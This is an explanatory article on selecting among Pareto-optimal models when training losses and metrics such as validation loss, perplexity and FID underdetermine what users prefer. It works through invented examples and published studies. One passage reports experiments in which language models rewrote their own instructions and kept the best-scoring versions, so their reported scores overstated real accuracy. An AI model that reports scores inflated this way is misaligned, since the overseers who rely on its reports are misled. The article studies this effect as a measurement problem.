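# Choosing among Pareto-optimal models when training losses underdetermine what users want

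## Why a Pareto front does not pick a model

Multi-objective model selection means choosing one trained model from several candidates using more than one measure of quality. Developers usually want several things from a model, such as accurate answers at low cost, and the candidate that does best on one measure seldom does best on the others. A common first step is to discard every candidate that some other candidate beats on at least one measure and at least equals on the rest. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. The front usually contains more than one model, so somebody still has to choose, and the measures may be poor guides to which model users would choose.

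### Losses, checkpoints and weightings

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce another number called the loss. For a model that predicts house prices, the loss might be the squared difference between the predicted and actual price, averaged over many sales. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Some methods instead increase a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed.

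Almost every loss is a proxy, a measure used in place of what people care about because it is easier or faster to obtain. For example, people want useful answers, but a developer can compute log loss millions of times a day without asking anyone whether the answers are useful.

A developer with K losses, L₁ to L_K, needs some way to push on all of them at once. The usual way is to multiply each loss by a weight and add the results:

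S = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K

S is the weighted sum, and the list of weights is the weighting. The survey *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (Peitz and Hotegni, 2024) calls this the simplest technique and points out that much ordinary training uses it implicitly. Many developers add a penalty on large parameters to stop a network from memorising its data, and this penalty is in effect a second loss with its own weight.

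Training can produce many candidate models. Each weighting needs its own training run, and because each run starts from random parameters, two runs with the same weighting end with different parameters. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters made during a run, in case the run crashes and because the last copy is not always the best. Five weightings, three random starts per weighting and ten checkpoints per run make 150 models. A team that is unsure of its weights can deliberately train with many weightings or starting points and choose after seeing the trade-offs, as Peitz and Hotegni describe, although neither method guarantees good coverage of the possible compromises.

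### Dominance and the front

Model x dominates model y if

L_k(x) ≤ L_k(y) for every k, and L_k(x) < L_k(y) for at least one k.

The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. (Strictly, Peitz and Hotegni use "front" for the loss values and "Pareto set" for the models that have them. Everyday usage lets "front" cover both.)

Suppose two models have equal losses on coding and one is better at poetry. Under the definition above, that model dominates. But a user who only writes code has no reason to prefer it, and might prefer the other because it is cheaper. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on ranking language models from paired comparisons, therefore discards a model only when another is better on every measure.

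When ten candidates are compared on two unrelated measures, about three remain on the Pareto front on average. With three unrelated measures, about five remain, and the number keeps rising as measures are added. Even more remain when the measures conflict, as training losses often do. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) observes that the front shrinks to a single model only if that model dominates all the others. *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives* (Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues, 2020) notes that even a team that has computed the whole front still needs some criterion for choosing a point on it.

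### Four checkpoints: an invented example

Suppose a team has saved four checkpoints of a chat assistant. L₁ measures errors on factual questions, and L₂ measures failures to follow instructions about format. The numbers are invented. The last three columns give the weighted sum wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂ for three values of w, the weight on factual errors.

| Checkpoint | L₁ | L₂ | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
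| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.443 | 0.435 | 0.428 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.488 | 0.475 | 0.463 |

B dominates D because both of its losses are lower (0.42 against 0.45, and 0.45 against 0.50). Nothing dominates B, because A is worse on format and C is worse on facts. A and C each have the lowest value on one loss, so nothing dominates them either. The front is A, B and C.

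B never comes first in the weighted sum, though, for any w between 0 and 1, not just the three in the table. B's score is 0.45 − 0.03w, which never falls below 0.42. A's score is 0.60 − 0.40w, which is at most 0.40 when w is at least 0.5. C's score is 0.20 + 0.40w, which is at most 0.40 when w is at most 0.5. So at every w, A or C scores lower than B.

B is an unsupported point, which *ParetoChat* (2026) defines as a point on the front that no weighted sum can return as its best. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, warns that the literature contains several conflicting definitions of "supported". On a plot of the four checkpoints with L₁ across and L₂ up, every point on the straight line from A to C has L₁ + L₂ = 0.80. B's losses sum to 0.87, so it lies on the far side of that line from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight edge outwards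 from the origin until it touches a candidate, and at any tilt the edge touches A or C before B.

If all the weights are positive, the candidate with the lowest weighted sum is always on the front, because any model that dominated it would have an even lower sum. But choosing by weighted sum can miss good models such as B, which a team would have to choose if it could not accept a loss above 0.45 on either measure. Other rules can find such models, including one that minimizes the largest weighted loss instead of the total.

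The gap matters for training as well as for selection. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that weighted sums cannot in general reach every point on the front, even for two-layer linear networks. A team that trains only on weighted sums, and runs each one to its optimum, would never produce a model like B. In practice such a model can still turn up, because training rarely reaches the optimum and a checkpoint from halfway through a run can land anywhere.

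Now suppose the team shows all four checkpoints to users, and they like D best. When a request is ambiguous, D asks what the person meant, while A, B and C guess, and neither loss measures this difference. If the team had followed the standard procedure and discarded the dominated models first, users would never have seen D.

The losses can leave the choice open, or point to the wrong model, for three reasons: nobody knows the right weights, the losses omit or mismeasure something users care about, and the scores contain noise. Each problem needs a different remedy.

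### Unknown weights

Setting D aside, suppose users care only about factual accuracy and format, in some fixed proportion. The weighted sum then picks A if w is above 0.5 and C if w is below it. A and C are very different models, and the choice of w has to come from outside the losses, because neither loss contains any information about how much one kind of failure matters relative to the other.

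Equal weights are an arbitrary choice when the losses are in arbitrary units. A and C tie at equal weights, for example, but doubling every value of L₂ breaks the tie without changing the models. C's total becomes 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 and A's becomes 0.20 + 1.20 = 1.40, so C wins.

Cortes and colleagues find no straightforward way to turn the requirements of a task into weights, and they note that developers mostly fall back on equal ones. In machine translation, for example, a developer might combine BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference, with METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms. The developer would then have to decide how much BLEU one point of METEOR is worth. Cortes and colleagues add that preferences shift over time and may be unobservable, and that parties who build a model together often want different things. *Selective Ensemble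 Based on Preference-Directed Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) describes the same difficulty for users: a weighted sum requires a complete statement of preferences, which they typically cannot give, while the Pareto front alone ignores the partial preferences they could give.

Statisticians have faced a version of this problem for decades. *Model Selection using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Williams, Kendall and Hooten, 2018) shows that several textbook criteria for choosing a statistical model are weighted sums of the same two quantities, how badly the model fits the data and how many parameters it has. The Akaike criterion and the Bayesian information criterion both give misfit a weight of 2. They differ in the weight on the number of parameters, which is 2 for the Akaike criterion and log n for the Bayesian one, where n is the number of data points. In the paper's example, a count of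 bird species in 48 American states and Washington, D.C., n is 49 and log n is about 3.9, so the Bayesian criterion penalizes each extra parameter almost twice as heavily. There are good theoretical arguments for both criteria, and Williams and colleagues report no consensus on which method is best.

They also argue that looking at the front before choosing does not avoid the question, since any choice from the front implies a preference among the measures. That seems right, though someone who picks B has a preference that no fixed exchange rate between L₁ and L₂ can express.

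### Omitted and mismeasured qualities

D poses a different problem, which choosing weights more carefully does not solve. B has a lower weighted sum than D at every weighting, so a team would still reject D even after asking many users how much facts matter relative to format.

Discarding dominated models is safe if users' satisfaction depends only on the measured losses and never falls when one of those losses falls. Under that condition, no dominated model can be better for users than the model that dominates it. The condition fails in the example, because users prefer D to B although B is better on both losses.

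Suppose the team repairs the omission by adding a third loss, the share of ambiguous requests on which the model guesses instead of asking. Say this is 0.90 for A, B and C and 0.30 for D. Then no model dominates D any more. If the team splits the remaining weight equally between L₁ and L₂, D has the lowest weighted sum once the new loss carries more than one ninth of the total weight. Adding a measure can bring a discarded model back onto the front, but it cannot push a model off unless that model had tied with another on every earlier measure. Leaving out a relevant loss can therefore remove good candidates, while including too many losses only leaves too many models to choose from.

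Brill made this point about public planning in 1979, in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*: if a formal model omits important elements, the best plan may be among the options that the analysis classes as inferior. Research on generating alternatives starts from this idea. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), on the operation of electricity grids, recommends searching for several nearly optimal solutions and showing them to a human decision-maker, who may value some of them for reasons that are hard to express mathematically. In the four-checkpoint example, D is only 0.03 and 0.05 behind B, so a team that kept every model within 0.05 of the front on both losses would still have had D to show to users.

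Mismeasurement is a problem related to omission, in which a loss exists for the right quality but tracks it badly. Cortes and colleagues mention that BLEU, because it counts matching words, leads developers to systems that overfit to short sentences. Giving a mismeasured quality more weight pulls the choice further in the wrong direction, whereas an omitted quality has no influence on the choice. A team that gives BLEU a large weight because it cares about translation quality can therefore end up worse off than a team that cares less.

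### Noisy scores and selection bias

The example treated the losses as exact. Real scores come from a finite set of test prompts, and often from raters who disagree, so each score is the true value plus some error.

Noise in the measured losses makes it uncertain which models are on the front. If each loss in the example had an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the measured losses would fail to show B dominating D about one time in three. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) picks one configuration from each of its fronts by hand because automated rules for finding the bend in the curve can be sensitive to sampling noise.

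Noise also makes the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose N candidates all have the same true quality q, where higher is better. Each measured score is q + sZ, where s is the standard deviation of the error and Z is an independent standard normal draw for each candidate. If the team picks the candidate with the highest score, that score overstates its true quality by s·m(N) on average, where m(N) is the expected value of the largest of the N draws.

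To find m(N), write Φ(x) for the probability that one draw falls below x, and φ(x) for the normal density. The largest draw is below x only if all N draws are, which has probability Φ(x)^N. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, N·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(N−1), and its average is

m(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

with the integral running over all x. This is the case for the largest draw of a general formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for every rank. There is no simple closed form for large N, but a computer evaluates the integral easily. It comes to 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The best of ten equally good models therefore appears about 1.54s better than it is, and the best of 27 about 2.0s better. When the scores are losses the signs flip, and the lowest loss is too low by the same amount.

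Suppose each candidate plays 500 test comparisons against a reference model and has a true win rate of 50%. The standard deviation of its measured win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest measured win rate will average about 53.4% among ten such candidates and about 54.5% among 27, although every candidate is exactly as good as the reference. A popular shortcut, √(2 ln N), exaggerates this effect, putting the expected maximum for ten candidates at 2.15 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.54. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, caution that the shortcut holds only for large N.

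*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect one of its names. Surprisingly, the bias can arise even when each individual estimate is unbiased, because it comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate. It is largest when the candidates are equally good, because the winner is then always the one with the largest error. As real differences grow, the choice depends more on true quality. A correction to the article (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. The average overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equal, 0.54 when their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they lie two apart. The original article printed 0.22 for the middle case because of a simulation error, so the bias shrinks more slowly than it first reported.

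Two more assumptions need to be relaxed. Candidates usually face the same test prompts, so a batch of easy prompts raises all their scores together. This shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins, so the s in the formula should include only the errors that differ between candidates. The candidates' true qualities also vary. Hu and Tang show that if they vary normally with standard deviation t, then on average a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real, which is half when quality varies as much as the error does.

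*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the winner's inflated estimate from regret, the true quality lost by not picking the best option. When the models are equally good, any pick has zero regret, and the only harm is a false report of progress. But when Smith and Winkler's three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the choice is wrong 27% of the time.

The inflation can be large when tests are small. In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Rescoring the starting and final versions on fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain. Rescoring would not help D, because its advantage does not appear in the scores.

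### Which users, and when

So far, "what users want" has meant a favourite that users can identify. The phrase has at least three meanings: what people approve of immediately, what they approve of later, and what actually benefits them. For example, D's clarifying questions are slightly annoying but lead to a better answer a minute later, so D might serve people best even if another model gets higher immediate ratings.

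*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen et al., 2026) compared immediate and later approval. Eight people rated their chatbot conversations straight away, then again after an email suggested that they had acted on the topic, on average 44 hours later. In the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust fell 32 times and rose 8 times. The evidence is thin because the sample is tiny, most of the conversations were about homework, and trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), which would not survive a standard correction for five tests. A fall in trust is still plausible, since some problems with an answer, such as a confusing recipe, become clear only when people act on it.

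What users do can also differ from what benefits them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a media platform user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave, so more such items lengthen sessions whether or not the reflective side gets anything from them. Time spent and benefit rise together for some kinds of content, but for others, a platform that maximises time spent makes its users worse off, even if its only aim is to please them.

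Users want different things from a model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. People also disagreed about some features. Some wanted human-like behaviour or safety guardrails, and others objected to them. No checkpoint is everyone's favourite on such features, and an average rating mostly reflects who took part. Ratings can also hide the disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that models learn little from existing preference datasets about how people differ, because raters chose between answers that were too similar. If every answer is based on a guess about what an ambiguous request means, the ratings cannot show who would have preferred a clarifying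 question.

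## Validation loss against human ratings in text and image models

In the simplest selection problem, a team uses one loss to choose among the checkpoints of a single training run. It needs no weights to combine losses, and the Pareto front is just the checkpoint with the lowest loss. But people may prefer a different checkpoint, as they apparently would have in two language-model projects from 2022 and 2023. One popular score for image generators has even ranked models in nearly the reverse of viewers' order. In a large 2024 study of image generators, however, the loss matched viewers' judgments.

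### Validation loss, perplexity and overfitting

A network can lower its loss on the training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back some examples, never train on them, and compute the loss there. This number is the validation loss. For a language model, it is the usual log loss, averaged over a held-out text of T tokens (words or pieces of words):

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

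where p is the model's probability for each token, given those before it. Perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words. Perplexity rises and falls with the loss, so both measures pick the same checkpoint.

Early in a run, training loss and validation loss usually fall together. Later, the training loss may keep falling while the validation loss rises. This is the usual sign of overfitting, where the model learns peculiarities of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The textbook remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

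Developers still use validation loss to choose checkpoints. *HelpSteer3* (2025), which presents a collection of human feedback for training language models, held back 5% of its data for validation. It trained a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, at step 80. Training stopped after one epoch (one pass through the training data) because reward models of this type overfit if trained for longer.

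### InstructGPT and LIMA

To train InstructGPT, a family of language models that follow instructions, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on hired labelers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch. OpenAI trained them for 16 epochs anyway, because the extra epochs raised both reward-model scores and human ratings. It then chose the final fine-tuned models by reward-model score, having found that this score predicted human preference better than validation loss did.

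The reward model had learned from rankings by the same pool of about 40 contractors who did most of the rating, so some of the agreement could reflect their particular taste. This effect is probably small, because when OpenAI trained reward models on some labelers' rankings and tested them on others', accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%.

OpenAI still used validation loss for some decisions. When a fine-tuned model was only a starting point for reinforcement learning, a further stage of training on rewards, OpenAI trained it for two epochs and picked a learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, that gave low validation loss on both the labelers' answers and ordinary pretraining text. It trained the reward model for a single epoch because more epochs clearly worsened its validation loss. Validation loss suits a reward model well because it measures how accurately the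 model predicts people's choices, which is all the model is meant to do. A chat model is meant to write good answers, but its validation loss measures how well it predicts answers that somebody else wrote.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a sharper conflict. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters for 15 epochs on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange rose, but the model's answers improved. The team therefore chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 prompts that some of the authors had written.

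Two limitations weaken the evidence for this conflict. ChatGPT, rather than people, rated the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, almost as often as crowd workers agreed with each other (82%), but GPT-4 was a stronger model than the one that rated these answers. The held-out text also came entirely from Stack Exchange, which supplied 400 of the 1,000 training examples, so perplexity on other kinds of text might have changed differently.

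Crowd workers later compared the finished model with its competitors on 300 prompts, and rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. This suggests that the team picked a good checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity was worse, because the crowd workers never saw that one. Fifty prompts is also a small sample for choosing a checkpoint. If two checkpoints are equally good and every comparison has a winner, the measured win rate has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a team reading 50 answers can spot a bad checkpoint but can hardly tell the sixth epoch from the seventh.

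### How the loss can rise while the answers improve

Suppose every position in an answer has two equally good next words, which the reference answers use equally often, and all other words are bad. An early checkpoint gives the two good words equal probability but also gives a lot to the bad ones. A late checkpoint puts nearly all its probability on one of the good words.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
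| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the first good word | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the second good word | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Probability of all bad words together | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Validation loss | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| Perplexity | 2.86 | 3.98 |
| Chance that a 20-word answer has no bad word | 0.08% | 54% |

The late checkpoint has the worse loss but writes far better answers. Its loss is high because −log p grows very quickly as p approaches zero. When the reference uses the second of two good words, the late checkpoint's loss on that word is 2.66, about 25 times its loss when the reference uses the first, even though a reader would not mind which one the model wrote.

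How a developer generates answers can widen the gap. Zhou and colleagues sharpened the model's probabilities and then sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the total. With these settings, the late checkpoint in the example would write the first good word every time. The settings might also rescue the early checkpoint if its 0.30 probability of writing a bad word were spread thinly over many bad words. These settings affect what users see but not the validation loss.

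When a developer computes validation loss, the model always continues from the reference text, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model would go off course after its own mistake. The loss also gives every token the same weight. A wrong year may make a 200-token answer useless, but it affects only one two-hundredth of the average.

The example proves only that loss and quality can move in opposite directions, and the results in InstructGPT and LIMA may have other causes. It also doesn't show that more overfitting is always better. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues chose a checkpoint from before the last five epochs of training. A model that has converged on one phrasing also gives less varied answers, which matters to someone who asks for ten story ideas.

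### FID and what viewers like

Researchers who build image generators seldom choose by training loss alone. For years their standard score was the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network called Inception, trained to recognise objects in photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, with r for real and g for generated, then

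FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. A lower FID suggests that the generated images are more like real ones, as *DALL-Eval* (2022) explains.

Resembling real photographs and pleasing viewers are different goals. Suppose Fréchet inception distance (FID) is computed on a single feature, how vivid an image is, and real photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that reproduces this distribution has an FID of 0. One that makes only vivid images, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a worse FID of 4.25, even if every viewer prefers its pictures.

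Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, ran into this problem at Stability AI when they compared their new generator with two older versions of Stable Diffusion. They asked users to pick their favourite image from four models:

| Model | Share of users' choices |
| --- | --- |
| SDXL with an extra refinement step | 48.44% |
| SDXL | 36.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.71% |

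Raters chose one of the two forms of SDXL 85% of the time, yet SDXL had the worst FID. A team choosing by FID would have kept an older model. SDXL's developers ran the study, but a modest bias in their favour could not explain such a large margin.

*Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a dataset of choices made by people using image generators, compares automatic metrics with human raters on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Ranking models by FID had a correlation of −0.900 with the human raters, so the models with better FID tended to be the ones people liked less. PickScore, a model trained on people's choices, reached 0.917. FID ignores the prompt, so a correlation near zero would have been less surprising. The correlation is plausibly negative because people prefer polished pictures to the ordinary snapshots in MS-COCO, and a generator that makes more polished pictures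 gets a worse FID because they resemble those snapshots less.

FID also depends on how the researcher prepares the images. The usual method shrinks each whole image to 299 pixels, which removes fine detail. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), which presents a faster version of SDXL, also computes FID on a 299-pixel patch from the centre of each full-size image. The faster model scored worse than the original SDXL on whole images, probably because its images were less varied, but better on the patches. Choosing between these two rankings requires knowing whether users care more about variety or detail.

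Podell and colleagues still used FID to compare small models trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection on which the Inception network was also trained, and considered it reasonable for that purpose.

### Pixel error and two X-ray viewers

A natural loss for tasks such as compressing or denoising an image is the squared difference between each output pixel and the same pixel in a reference image. This loss favours blur. Suppose a thin hair is equally likely to cover the left or the right of two pixels, and a covered pixel has the value 1 and an uncovered one 0. A model that draws a sharp hair on one side has an error per pixel of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. A model that paints both pixels grey, with the value 0.5, always has an error of 0.25 per pixel. Painting them grey halves the average error, but most people would probably prefer a sharp hair in a slightly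 wrong place.

Some viewers do prefer a smoother image, though. In *User Loss*, Zarei, Stimpel and colleagues (2018) worked on the live X-ray images that doctors watch during procedures, where some doctors find noise distracting and others want crisp edges. No reference image exists for this task, because users can recognise a good image but not produce one. So they showed two image experts four differently filtered versions of each of 50 X-rays and asked them to click on the best. They then trained a small filter for each expert with only six adjustable parameters, three for how much to blur at different scales and three for how large a detail must be to be kept.

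They tried three losses. Write e_q for the squared pixel difference between the filter's output and version q, and e_* for the difference from the version the user picked. The "best-match" loss is e_* alone, which pulls the output towards the chosen image. The "forced-choice" loss is

Σ_q max(e_* − e_q, 0),

which is positive only when the output is closer to some rejected version than to the chosen one. The "hybrid" loss is the sum of the two. Each loss is then added up over all the X-rays.

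With the hybrid loss, one expert's filter kept images sharper and the other's made them smoother. Zarei and colleagues then tested both filters on choices they had held back:

| Loss | Expert | Expert's own filter | Other expert's filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-match | 1 | 1431.1 | 1381.5 |
| Best-match | 2 | 2391.5 | 2436.7 |
| Forced-choice | 1 | 248.8 | 249.5 |
| Forced-choice | 2 | 964.9 | 253.1 |
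| Hybrid | 1 | 1771.1 | 1781.1 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 2359.1 | 2675.9 |

Lower losses are better, but they can be compared only within a row because the losses have different scales. The hybrid loss was the only one under which each expert's choices fitted their own filter better than the other expert's. Under best-match, the first expert's choices fitted the second expert's filter better, and under forced-choice, the second expert's choices fitted the first expert's filter better by a wide margin.

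Two experts are too few to show how tastes vary, and the first expert's advantage under the hybrid loss is only 0.6%, compared with 12% for the second. The team also judged the filters by their loss on past clicks and did not ask the experts to compare the finished images. Still, if the experts' tastes differ in this way, no single filter setting is best for both. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) extends the idea to 631 Pick-a-Pic users, fitting a preference model to each and testing it on 50 held-out choices per user.

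Pixel error can still be useful as one loss among several. Most image generators compute their loss on a compressed version of the image, so the loss can miss flaws in fine detail. At Meta, Zhang, Motwani and colleagues (2024) added a second loss on the decompressed pixels while fine-tuning a generator. Annotators who knew nothing about the project compared images from 600 prompts and found the new version more appealing in 34.8% of comparisons and the old one in 16.6%, with the rest tied. They also preferred the new version on visible flaws such as misplaced limbs, by 32.8% to 9.3%. The advantage in appeal was smaller on an older, weaker generator, at 41.5% to 34.4%.

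Zhang and colleagues set the weight on the pixel loss to 8 for one model and 2 for another, without input from users, to bring the two losses to a similar size. They evaluated the models with human comparisons instead of FID because they believed FID tracks human preference poorly.

### When the loss and the viewers agreed

The best evidence that validation loss tracks human ratings comes from Stable Diffusion 3, a successor to SDXL. Models of this kind learn to predict how to remove random noise mixed into an image, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports validation loss on COCO, measured every 50,000 steps, for models of several sizes trained for 500,000 steps each. The loss fell smoothly as models grew and trained for longer, and it was highly correlated with human preference and with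 two automatic tests of how well images match their prompts. A preliminary study of video models found a similar link with human preference. The paper plots these relationships but gives no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how many pairs of models the loss would have ranked wrongly.

This result can hold alongside the InstructGPT and LIMA findings. One reason is simply that models of different sizes differ more. Suppose a model's quality is −aL + e, where L is its loss, a is a positive constant, and e covers everything about quality that the loss misses. If e is unrelated to L, the correlation between low loss and quality is

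k / √(k² + 1),

where k is the spread of aL across the candidates divided by the spread of e. Among models of very different sizes, k might be 3, which gives a correlation of 0.95. Among neighbouring checkpoints of one run, losses are nearly equal and k might be 0.3, which gives 0.29. The loss is equally informative about quality in both cases, but it is a good guide to the first choice and a poor guide to the second.

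A narrow range of losses can weaken a correlation but cannot turn a positive relationship into a negative one, so the reversal in LIMA needs another explanation, most likely overfitting. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 passes over the same 1,000 examples. The Stable Diffusion 3 models were trained on a huge collection of images, and their validation loss was still falling when training ended. Validation loss is therefore probably a better guide to quality while it is still falling than after it starts rising, whatever the size of the model.

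Before its scaling study, the Stable Diffusion 3 team compared 61 training set-ups. It could not choose among them by loss, because losses from different set-ups measure different things and are not directly comparable. The team instead took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run and compared these checkpoints on a version of FID and on CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption according to a network trained on images and captions. It gave rank 1 to every set-up that no other dominated, removed those, gave rank 2 to the set-ups that were then undominated, and continued until all were ranked. It repeated this for 24 combinations of dataset and settings and averaged the ranks.

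The winning set-up had an average rank of 1.54, but another set-up sometimes dominated it:

| Set-up | ImageNet CLIP | ImageNet FID | CC12M CLIP | CC12M FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner, rf/lognorm(0.00, 1.00) | 0.250 | 45.78 | 0.224 | 89.91 |
| rf/mode(1.75) | 0.253 | 44.39 | 0.218 | 94.06 |
| rf/lognorm(0.50, 0.60) | 0.256 | 80.41 | 0.233 | 120.84 |

Higher CLIP and lower FID are better. rf/mode(1.75) dominates the winner on ImageNet but is dominated by it on the captioned images of CC12M. The set-up in the last row has the highest CLIP score of the three on both datasets and by far the worst FID. Averaging the ranks favored a set-up that did fairly well everywhere. That rule is sensible for a general-purpose generator, but the team would have had reason to choose differently if it had cared about only one kind of image.

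### Perplexity as a yardstick in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models with each other's and to inform shared safety standards, a much larger purpose than choosing checkpoints. The measure is the loss of the base model, which has been pretrained on a very large body of text but has not yet undergone any reinforcement learning. Under the proposal, developers could agree on limits and not cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models.

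OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

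Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with an index of overall capability beside the loss:

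| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Choosing among these models by pretraining loss would ignore the training that came after pretraining. The capability index is also a proxy, so these figures do not show which model users preferred.

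According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan also objects that a developer could shift the measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

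In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models with public parameters to estimate how much progress perplexity doesn't capture. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on a capability index rose over time at 52% of the rate of the best public models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for perplexity on code, web text or other data. If it also held for the leading private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

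## Sparse autoencoders chosen by sparsity and reconstruction error

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, which is itself a neural network. To choose among sparse autoencoders, researchers have usually compared them on two measures from the training loss, sparsity and reconstruction error. Practical tests published in 2025 gave different rankings, but a 2026 audit found two of those tests unreliable.

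### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each contributes to many unrelated concepts. A common theory is that the model stores each concept, or feature, as a direction (a fixed pattern across the whole list) and adds up the patterns of the features that are present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose sum might include features for "country", "North America" and "starts with C".

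A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the terms of that sum. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list h, nearly all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds x from the few entries that are not zero:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

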